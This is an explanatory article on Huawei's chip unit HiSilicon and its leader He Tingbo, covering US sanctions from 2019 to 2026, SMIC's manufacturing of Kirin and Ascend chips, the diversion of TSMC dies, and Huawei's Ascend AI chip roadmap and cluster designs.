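# HiSilicon's leadership and Huawei's Ascend AI chips under US sanctions

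## He Tingbo, HiSilicon and the US restrictions of 2019 and 2020

HiSilicon (Haisi in Chinese) is the wholly owned chip design company of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones. It designs the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and the Ascend chips, which are used to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted Huawei's access to American technology since May 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to the Taiwanese factories that made HiSilicon's best chips. The person most closely associated with HiSilicon's response is He Tingbo, also known as Teresa He (He is the family name), an engineer who runs Huawei's semiconductor business.

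### Designers, foundries, nodes and dies

HiSilicon designs chips but owns no factories, so its chips are made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Its engineers use specialised software to turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them, and then to check that layout for errors. Fortune (2019) reported that HiSilicon used programs from two American suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence. HiSilicon also licenses designs for processor cores and graphics units from the British company Arm, and has built its Kirin chips around them.

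The foundry prints the finished layout with light, layer by layer, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. A packaged chip may hold one die or several. A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. Foundries name nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors, so a designer can fit more computing into the same area and usually use less power for it.

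A chip layout follows the design rules of one foundry's node, such as the narrowest wires its machines can print, so a designer cannot simply send the same file to another foundry. HiSilicon's main foundry was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held in July, chief executive C.C. Wei described the company's 5-nanometre node as the most advanced in the foundry industry. A phone maker that wanted to match Apple or Qualcomm had very few other foundries to choose from.

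### He Tingbo's career and titles

He Tingbo was born in Changsha in 1969. She studied semiconductor physics and communications engineering at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and joined Huawei as an engineer in 1996. Huawei had had a chip group, the Integrated Circuit Design Center, since 1991. In 2003 the company put her in charge of chip development with an annual budget of $400 million, according to a Reuters profile by Che and Baptista in May 2026, though they cite no document for the figure. Huawei formally set up HiSilicon in 2004. She helped build it from a small internal department, but its founding president was William Xu, a Huawei board member, according to a speaker biography from Tsinghua University (2022).

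Huawei's official biography, *Ms. He Tingbo*, lists her current titles as Director (a seat on Huawei's board), Chair of Huawei Scientist Committee, ITMT (integrated technology management team) Director, and President of the Semiconductor Business Dept. In the summer of 2025 she took on another job, which TrendForce's *Huawei Appointed He Tingbo as Head of Senior Talent Compensation Division* (2025) describes as a post in the human resources department at a time when Huawei badly wanted senior semiconductor specialists.

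None of these is an office in HiSilicon itself, and published accounts disagree about when she was its president. She had that title, or one translated that way, in May 2019, when newspapers called her either president or chief executive. Huawei's biography lists the presidency among her past posts, without dates. But DigiTimes' *Huawei's semiconductor matriarch charges forward with dual front*, from July 2025, still calls her HiSilicon's president. TrendForce's *HiSilicon Taps Tech Veteran Gao Ji as Chairman After Eric Xu’s Exit* (2025), citing the trade publication EE Times China, says she took over as president in September 2023, when Eric Xu gave up the posts of general manager and director. One possible explanation, which none of these accounts confirms, is that "president" may refer both to a management post inside Huawei, which she held by 2019, and to a registered office in the subsidiary,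 which changed hands in 2023.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, stepped down as HiSilicon's chairman and legal representative on 11 September 2025, and Gao Ji (Jeffery Gao) succeeded him. Gizmochina, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Xu had guided HiSilicon since 2008, that Gao had previously led its Shanghai division, and that Huawei did not comment on the reasons for the change. He Tingbo's authority over Huawei's chips comes from her post in the parent company, which she still held in May 2026.

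### Kirin and the first Ascend chips

HiSilicon's first well-known phone processor, the K3V2 of 2012, was a 40-nanometre chip. The company introduced the Kirin name in 2014 with a 28-nanometre chip, then adopted TSMC's new nodes almost as soon as they became available, reaching 16 nanometres in late 2015, 10 in 2017 and 7 in 2018. The Kirin 990 5G of late 2019 used a version of the 7-nanometre node in which TSMC printed some layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the newest form of lithography.

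The Kirin 970 of 2017 was the first chip in its line with AI hardware, a small unit for neural networks that HiSilicon had developed with the Chinese firm Cambricon. Huawei then replaced that unit with its own design, Da Vinci, which it also used for Ascend. Eric Xu announced the first two Ascend chips in October 2018. The Ascend 310 was a low-power chip for running finished models in cameras and other equipment. The Ascend 910, a large chip for training models in data centres, went on sale in August 2019. Huawei rated its peak speed at 256 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training at the time, and 512 trillion on 8-bit integers, with a maximum power draw of 310 watts. Real training programs run below peak speed on any chip. TSMC made the 910 on a 7-nanometre node.

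By the time of the launch, Huawei had been on a US trade blacklist for three months. Xu acknowledged on stage that Synopsys and Cadence could no longer work with the company and added, Fortune reported, that "there will always be alternative companies". Huawei could still release its most ambitious chip partly because of how the first restriction was written.

### The Entity listing of May 2019

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports need a licence, with effect from 16 May 2019. The bureau's notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cites a federal indictment on 13 counts, including the supply of US goods and financial services to Iran without a licence. It names HiSilicon Technologies and related companies in Wuhan, Suzhou and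 Shanghai. Suppliers now needed a licence to send any of the added companies any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and officials would review applications with a presumption of denial.

What Huawei lost depended on the scope of that phrase. It covered all goods of US origin, foreign goods with more than a certain percentage of controlled US content, and foreign goods caught by the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to things made abroad with US technology (Federal Register, 2020). In 2019 the foreign direct product rule applied only to items controlled for national security reasons and to some military and space goods, and it depended on the country of destination. An ordinary phone processor that TSMC made in Taiwan to HiSilicon's own design was therefore not covered, even though TSMC used American machines to make it.

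The listing therefore mainly affected the chips Huawei bought from other companies, which were worth more than those it designed itself. In 2018, HiSilicon designed more than $7.5 billion worth of chipsets for Huawei, while Huawei bought about $21 billion worth from outside sellers, according to figures from Eric Xu in Sixth Tone's *Blocked From US Market, Huawei Chipmaker Pens Scathing Letter*. Huawei's imports from US firms, which included much besides chips, were about $11 billion a year.

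### The letter to staff

He Tingbo wrote to HiSilicon's employees early on 17 May 2019. She told them that the company had planned years earlier for a day when "all American advanced chips and technologies would be unobtainable", and had developed replacements, which she called spare tyres, that it hoped never to need. She said they would now all go into use overnight and would secure the "continuous supply of most products", in the translation by the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s chip unit says it prepared years ago for doomsday scenario*. Che and Baptista's profile quotes her description of the staff's work as "building a backup lifeline for Huawei and for the whole country". She also urged employees towards self-reliance in the technology of future products.

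Huawei confirmed that the letter was genuine. Within hours, posts about it on the Chinese platform Weibo had drawn more than 210 million views. Li wrote in *Meet Teresa He*, a newspaper profile published later that month, that the letter's author had been little known to the public before.

The letter was emotional but gave few details. It did not list the backup chips or explain where they would come from, and reporters interpreted it differently. Yicai Global's *Huawei Chip Stocks Will Last Over One Year* described the backup as a stockpile that would last at least a year. Shine's *Huawei will use its own chips against US ban* described it as a set of chips that HiSilicon had developed independently. Huawei probably had both, since two research firms had separately reported that it had been hoarding US components for almost a year. Huawei could keep reordering chips of its own design after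 the stockpile ran out, as long as a factory would make them.

Doubts arose from the first day, and the strongest concerned manufacturing. Caixin's *Huawei Unit Says It Can Help Ensure Chip Supply Without U.S. Tech* (2019) cited reports by the investment bank Jefferies, which pointed out that HiSilicon used Synopsys technology to design its chips and could not replace certain chipmaking tools that only American companies provided. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more guarded than He Tingbo. "We will not easily function without U.S. chips," he told Chinese journalists that month, as translated in a16z's *Field Notes*, though he too spoke of backup plans.

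### The foreign direct product rule of 2020

A year later, the US government decided that the listing had left gaps. In May 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* said that Huawei was still designing chips with US software and "commissioning their production in overseas foundries using U.S. equipment". Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross referred to rules "exploited by Huawei and HiSilicon".

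The new rule took effect on 15 May 2020. It left the general foreign direct product rule as it was and added a special version for Huawei and its listed affiliates, by way of a footnote to their entries on the Entity List. Under the text in the Federal Register, two kinds of foreign-made item came under US control:

- a chip design, if Huawei or HiSilicon produced it with specified US technology or software, such as the design programs described above;
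- a chip, if it came from a Huawei or HiSilicon design and if the plant, or any equipment essential to making it, was itself the product of specified US technology or software.

A supplier needed a licence once it knew that such an item was going to Huawei. Essential equipment included testing machines, so a single American-derived tool on the production line was enough to trigger the requirement. This applied even when the foundry was in Taiwan and the finished chip contained no American parts. Chips already in production on 15 May could ship without a licence if they left before 14 September 2020, a grace period of 120 days.

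TSMC complied at once. When an analyst asked on its July call whether it would still be selling to Huawei at the end of the year, management replied that the company had accepted no new orders and started no new production for Huawei since 15 May, and that "we do not plan to ship wafers after September 14".

The May rule applied only to chips made from Huawei's own designs, so Huawei could still buy a standard chip from another foreign designer, even if the same foundry had made it on the same American machines. On 17 August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the control to foreign chips made with the specified US technology or equipment, "no matter from whose design", whenever they would go into something that Huawei produced, purchased or ordered, or whenever Huawei was a party to the sale.

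Listed companies had been using a foundry's own design rules to get home-grown chipsets made outside the controls, which the bureau gave as an example of what it wanted to stop. White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* quotes a State Department comment that named both "alternative chip production" and off-the-shelf chips as targets. The August rule also put 38 more affiliates on the list, most of them cloud computing units and customer laboratories. The bureau refused one industry association's request to exempt certain radio and signal-conversion chips on old nodes, such as 28 or 130 nanometres. Its one notable concession was to consider licences case by case for items that could support only telecom equipment below 5G.

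In its July answer, TSMC described its plans while the bureau was still considering public comments. A looser final rule might have changed those plans, but the August rule was tighter. Huawei announced that production of its Kirin chips would stop from 15 September 2020. The date usually given for the end of TSMC's supply, 14 September, is therefore based on the legal deadline and what the two companies said they would do.

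### Spare designs without a foundry

The backup plan seems to have worked reasonably well against the loss that He Tingbo described in May 2019. Huawei went on launching products, including the Ascend 910 and the Kirin 990 5G, for more than a year after the listing. Ross complained in 2020 that Huawei had stepped up its "indigenization effort", which makes it unlikely that the spare tyres were a bluff. It is impossible to check whether they kept up supply of "most products", because nobody outside the company knows which products He Tingbo meant.

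The plan did not cover the loss of the foundry. A spare design can replace an American chip only if somebody can manufacture it, and HiSilicon depended on TSMC for that. The plan probably deepened this dependence, since every bought-in chip that HiSilicon replaced with an advanced design of its own meant another order for an outside foundry. Jefferies had identified this weakness within a day of the listing, and the 2020 rules targeted it.

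Switching to another advanced foundry would not have helped, because the same condition about American equipment applied to all of them. On the July call, an analyst asked whether TSMC might build an advanced production line without American content in the next five to ten years. Wei replied that progress would be "extremely challenging" on those terms and that TSMC was not working on it. Since the world's leading foundry saw no way to do without American tools, HiSilicon, which had never run a factory, could not do so by September.

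Huawei could still stock up. Brett Simpson of Arete Research said on the same call that he expected TSMC to ship wafers to Huawei "probably at elevated levels" in the third quarter, ahead of the deadline. A stockpile would keep some products on sale for a time, but it could not supply a new generation of chips. For those, HiSilicon needed a foundry willing to work for it under the new rules, which covered transfers within China as well as exports to China. It turned to the Chinese foundry SMIC, which also relied on American equipment.

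## How Huawei's chips were made after the loss of TSMC, 2020 to 2025

Huawei saved its last TSMC processors for expensive phones. The Mate 40, launched in October 2020, used the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on its 5-nanometre node before the September deadline. HiSilicon then released no new flagship phone chip for almost three years. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020. Huawei's 2022 flagship, the Mate 50, used a processor from the American company Qualcomm and lacked 5G because Qualcomm's US licence covered only 4G chips.

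HiSilicon had some experience with SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), which in 2020 began making a mid-range phone processor for it, the Kirin 710A, on a 14-nanometre node. TSMC had made the original version of that chip two years earlier on a 12-nanometre node, so HiSilicon's engineers had already adapted one design to SMIC's design rules. But SMIC's 14-nanometre node was three generations behind the one used for the Kirin 9000. To get closer, SMIC had to work without EUV machines, because the Dutch government has not let ASML, the only company that makes them, ship one to China.

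### Printing 7-nanometre chips with DUV light

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light. Engineers estimate the width as k × wavelength ÷ NA, where NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k cannot fall below 0.25 for a regular pattern of lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. That gives lines about 36 nanometres wide, which repeat every 72 nanometres or so once the gaps between them are counted. In the densest layers of a 7-nanometre-class chip, the lines have to repeat about every 40 nanometres. (The "7" is a label for the generation and does not match any length on the chip.)

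Multipatterning gets round this limit by building one layer in several passes. In the simplest version, the foundry prints and etches every second line, then uses a second mask for the rest. A more elaborate version starts with widely spaced ridges. The foundry coats the sides of each ridge with a thin film and removes the ridge, which leaves two fine lines in place of one. Self-aligned quadruple patterning does this twice to produce four lines. Further exposures then cut the lines to length. Huawei has filed patents that involve self-aligned quadruple patterning, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

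Each extra pass takes time on the lithography, coating and etching machines, so a factory of a given size finishes fewer wafers a month and each wafer costs more. Extra passes also lower the yield, the share of dies that work, because the foundry has to align every pass with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and a stray particle at any step can ruin a die. If twenty extra steps each spoiled 0.5% of the dies, together they would spoil nearly 10%.

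TSMC had already made its first 7-nanometre chips, including HiSilicon's Kirin 980 of 2018, using only DUV light, and adopted EUV later. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note that ASML could still ship one suitable DUV model, the NXT:1980, to China, even to some of SMIC's plants. They judge it fully capable of making 7-nanometre-class chips, and probably finer ones if somebody subsidises the cost of low output and yield.

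### The Kirin 9000S

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023. The Express Tribune's *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported that the phone's published specifications mentioned satellite calls but did not describe the chipset's power. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to analyse them, opened one within days and found a new HiSilicon processor, the Kirin 9000S. Markings and other features on the die suggested that SMIC had made it. The analysts measured the spacing of the transistors' gates and fins and of the lowest layers of wiring. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre node but coarser than those of 5-nanometre chips, and the firm identified the process as N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7-nanometre process.

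The die measured 107 square millimetres, compared with 105 for the Kirin 9000. Since SMIC's process is less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre node, the new chip probably has fewer transistors than the one it replaced. The design was also new, with processor and graphics cores that TechInsights calls homegrown.

US officials had some warning, because in July 2022 analysts found an early SMIC 7-nanometre process in a bitcoin-mining chip. Such chips repeat one simple circuit and need very little memory, whereas N+2 could produce a complete phone processor with its memory cells. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes the Kirin as the first commercial product the firm had identified that used such a process from a Chinese foundry. In October 2022 the US government restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, in effect trying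 to hold them near that level. Three weeks after the Mate 60 Pro appeared, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. For phones, doubts about volume did not last long, because Huawei used SMIC's process in one flagship series after another.

The US government tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2023 and again in December 2024. It had been preparing the October 2023 update before the Mate 60 Pro came out, so the phone can't have been the only cause. In May 2024 it also revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to keep selling Huawei some processors. SMIC kept the DUV machines it already had under these measures.

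### From N+2 to N+3

SMIC took longer to move to a 5-nanometre process. Sohail reported in *Huawei’s Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced* that the Kirin 9010, used in the Pura 70 phones of 2024, was made on the same 7-nanometre process as the 9000S. The Kirin 9020, used in the Mate 70 series later that year, was also made on that process. Wccftech attributed the delay to 5-nanometre yields that appeared too low for commercial use.

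The next process, N+3, reached customers in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled version of the foundry's 7-nanometre-class process that brings SMIC closer to a true 5-nanometre equivalent. TechInsights also found it substantially less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*.

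Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power for AI, estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach 137 million. Density figures depend on which circuits are counted, and Huawei's roadmap gives 155 million for its 2025 Kirin, so the ratio between SMIC and TSMC is more useful than either number alone. By Epoch AI's figures, a circuit that fills 330 square millimetres on N3P would need roughly 650 on N+3.

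### Why large dies are expensive for SMIC

The extra area is more of a problem for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips are already large. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, whose die measures 137 square millimetres. SMIC does not publish its yields, but Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of these dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that density to the logic dies of two Ascend chips. Its counts are for a standard 300-millimetre wafer, which has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, and ignore the waste at the wafer's edge.

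| Die | Area (mm²) | Implied yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% (assumed) | 516 | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | 177 | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | 106 | 19 |

The Ascend 910C of 2025 and the Ascend 950 of 2026 each contain two logic dies. On these assumptions, one wafer would provide enough dies for about nine 910Cs or 31 950s. Although each 950 has 40% less logic silicon than a 910C, the wafer would still provide twice as much working silicon in total. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

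These percentages are only rough, because the Kirin 9020 and the Ascend 950 come from different SMIC processes, which may have different defect densities, and because a designer can make some faulty dies usable by switching off the damaged part. If 90% of the Kirin dies worked, the same formula would give yields of 74% for the 400-square-millimetre die and 60% for the larger one. The smaller die has the higher yield in either case, but its advantage is much greater on an immature process.

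Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Ascend dies took up a relatively small part of SMIC's production because phone processors made better business sense. They expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year. Huawei was also equipping its own factories, and they estimated that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, but SMIC still did all of Huawei's high-volume production in China.

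### Who made the Ascend 910B and 910C

The 910B and its successor, the 910C, were Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) say that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had examined by April 2025 contained TSMC dies. They call the belief that the 910C is made in China a common misconception.

The first public evidence came in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a die from TSMC. Freifeld (2025) reported in *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* that the die matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Epoch AI says that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers this way. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Freifeld that TSMC had made nearly three million such dies and that they had probably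 ended up with Huawei. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues give 2.9 million. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, published by Tom's Hardware, says that US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies the figure was more than two million. Nobody has published shipping records that would settle the number.

TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. In October it told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity", according to its annual report for 2024. TSMC maintains that it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Huawei said it had not had chips made at TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. The teardown is consistent with TSMC's account if TSMC believed it was working for Sophgo. It is much harder to reconcile with the denials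 from Sophgo and Huawei, since the die was inside a Huawei product.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. The department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025 and issued a rule on foundries' checks of their customers. Under the rule, a foundry needs a licence to export certain advanced chips unless a trusted designer attests to their performance or an acceptable packaging firm verifies their transistor count (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). Freifeld's sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. The department had taken no public action against TSMC by April 2025.

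A year after the first teardown, TechInsights again found TSMC dies, this time in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A 910C consists of two 910B dies in one package. TSMC said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg that the dies appeared to be the ones analysed in October 2024, not more recent products. This is consistent with Huawei having used stockpiled dies.

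The stockpile may have been large enough to supply nearly all of Huawei's AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Each 910B has one die and each 910C has two, so these chips needed 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If packaging ruined a fifth of the dies, Huawei would have used up to 2.8 million, slightly fewer than the 2.9 million from TSMC. The analysts' totals also include Ascend dies that SMIC made in this period, so some TSMC dies were probably left over. The analysts expected the stock to run out by mid-2026.

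US controls on foundries remained uncertain for some time after the affair. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce January's broader AI chip rules, and in August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained that this had left the foundry rule in doubt too, as Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the ways a foundry can show that a customer's chip falls outside the controls, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. TSMC has since told affected Chinese customers to get US licences for orders at 16 nanometres and below, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). This could hurt Huawei indirectly, because Chinese designers that lose access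 to TSMC will want more of SMIC's capacity.

### What "domestic" meant in 2025

By 2025, SMIC was making Huawei's flagship phone processors in China to HiSilicon's designs. SMIC still relied on imported machines, including DUV scanners from the Netherlands and equipment from the United States and Japan.

Ascend chips were Chinese mostly in their design. In the samples that outside analysts opened, the logic dies came from Taiwan, and the 910C's stacked memory came from South Korea. Teardowns cover too few chips to establish SMIC's exact share, but shipment estimates also suggest it was small. Huawei's output of AI chips in 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what China could manufacture by itself. The Ascend 950 is better evidence because it uses smaller dies made by SMIC.

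## Ascend chips, memory supply and Huawei's AI computing plans, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the company's single chips were still a generation behind American ones. He said Huawei made up the difference with mathematics and by joining many chips into clusters. He also said the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements.

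In September 2025, Eric Xu presented a product plan based on this argument. In his keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), he repeated his warning that mainland China would trail in process nodes for a relatively long time. He then gave the first public Ascend roadmap, which promised a new generation every year with twice the computing power of the last. In an interview reported by Sun (2025), he said that foreign companies "may be able to build better individual chips" but could not build a linked system like Huawei's.

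David Wang, another rotating chairman, brought part of the plan forward on 17 September 2026. Huawei had promised the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027, but Wang said that one version, the 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the other, the 960PR, in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) reports that the 960DT will have 288 GB of memory. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) reports that the Ascend 980 is due in 2029.

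| Chip | Launch planned in 2025 | Position in late 2026 | 8-bit speed | Memory and bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | In production since Q1 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | In use since September 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Due Q1 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Due Q3 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | – |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | Due 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s |
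| 980 | – | Due 2029 | – | – |

One petaflops (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Xu announced these speeds in 2025, when Huawei still listed the 960 as a single chip.

### What had shipped by December 2026

Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, up from the roughly 300 systems and 20 customers Xu had reported a year earlier. Wang gave no breakdown, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes the 1,000 as systems built from the older 910C. At the maximum of 384 chips each, 1,000 systems would hold 384,000 910Cs. That is plausible, since Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 653,000 in 2025 alone.

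The 950DT arrived on schedule, and in September 2026 Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch started a liquid-cooled cluster with room for 1,024 of the chips. A second cluster, which cost about $150 million, opened in the southern port of Shantou in November to serve customers abroad, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei Cloud began renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and overseas on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

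It is less clear whether any customer has a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei designed to join 8,192 950DTs. Huawei planned to show the system publicly for the first time in July 2026, according to Li's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (2026). In September, Huawei said that Ascend 950 "supernodes" were in commercial use, but it uses that word for linked systems of various sizes, and the Shanghai cluster has room for only an eighth of the 8,192 chips. A much larger order may come from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, which plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

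### One compute die, two kinds of memory

The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die but different memory. A language model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, so the chip does many calculations on each piece of data it fetches. During decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's weights again, along with stored results from earlier tokens. Reading 100 GB at each step takes about 63 milliseconds with the 950PR's memory bandwidth and 25 with the 950DT's.

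Xu presented the split as a way to save customers money. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, uses what he called a low-cost form of HBM. The 950DT, for decode and training, uses a faster kind.

Epoch AI thinks that an HBM shortage forced the choice, and that the 950PR's memory is probably closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. At the start of 2026, the Chinese manufacturer CXMT could supply LPDDR in quantity but made very little HBM. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth, and a purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The release dates also fit, since Huawei held back the 950DT until CXMT's HBM production had begun to grow.

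Both versions of the 950 have about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022 and reaches 1.98 PFLOPS. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is comparable to the H100's. The 950DT is much further behind Nvidia's newer B300, which reaches 13.5 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers and has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 2 PFLOPS and 4 TB/s for the 950DT. If a B300 costs $40,000 and a 950DT $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the gap per dollar is smaller, with the B300 offering 3.4 times as much computing and the same memory bandwidth. That would make the 950DT a more reasonable purchase for decode than for training, though its price is a guess.

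### Linking chips together

Xu compared the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with the NVL144, a system that Nvidia planned for late 2026. He said Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. By his figures, each Nvidia processor would have about 8.5 times the computing power of an Ascend chip. Nvidia was counting each package as two processors at the time, so the ratio per package is about 17.

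Large numbers of weak chips are useful only if they can exchange data quickly. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit on one chip, so its operators divide it among many, and each chip sits idle while it waits for results from the others. Huawei connects its chips with UnifiedBus, a protocol it began researching in 2019, which lets processors read each other's memory without going through a central processor. Xu said that Huawei's optical links could span more than 200 metres, with a delay of 2.1 microseconds.

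CloudMatrix 384, the first large system of this kind, has 384 Ascend 910Cs in 12 racks and switches in four more. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the network. Each of the system's 48 servers holds eight Ascends and seven switch chips. Each switch chip has 16 outgoing links, each to a different switch in a second tier, and every second-tier switch has 48 ports, one per server. The links that leave a server can carry as much data as the links inside it, so the network is non-blocking, meaning that all 384 chips can send at full speed at once. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server.

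Nvidia's current NVL72 rack is also non-blocking, but it connects only 72 chips. Each chip can send 0.9 TB/s to the others, compared with about 0.4 TB/s in CloudMatrix 384. Each can send only 0.1 TB/s outside the rack, so Nvidia's customers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside it.

Huawei cannot keep the non-blocking design for 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods joined by another layer of switches. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip, which is probably 1 TB/s in each direction. A chip can send data into the network at that rate, but data for a distant chip then has to share links with other traffic. For example, if the links out of a pod could carry a quarter of what its chips can send, and every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would get only 0.25 TB/s.

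Huawei does not publish the real ratio or the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem is. Its severity also depends on the workload. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of several hundred sub-networks. Operators can give each chip one or two experts and send it many very small messages. The bandwidth of the links then matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive those messages.

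Wang announced a smaller system for the Ascend 960 than Xu had planned. Xu had promised 15,488 chips and 30,000 PFLOPS at 8 bits. The new system has 4,096 chips and 8,000 PFLOPS. It matches the computing power of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD while using half as many chips. It also replaces 40,000 plug-in optical modules with 5,500 units mounted close to the chips, which Huawei says saves more than 550 kilowatts. Wang said that Huawei's superclusters, which join many such systems, could support up to a million processors.

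### Measured results on CloudMatrix 384

Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese firm SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in a system. They used 96 chips for prefill and 160 for decode, and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, its version for China.

| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Decode, tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
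| Ascend 910C, CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
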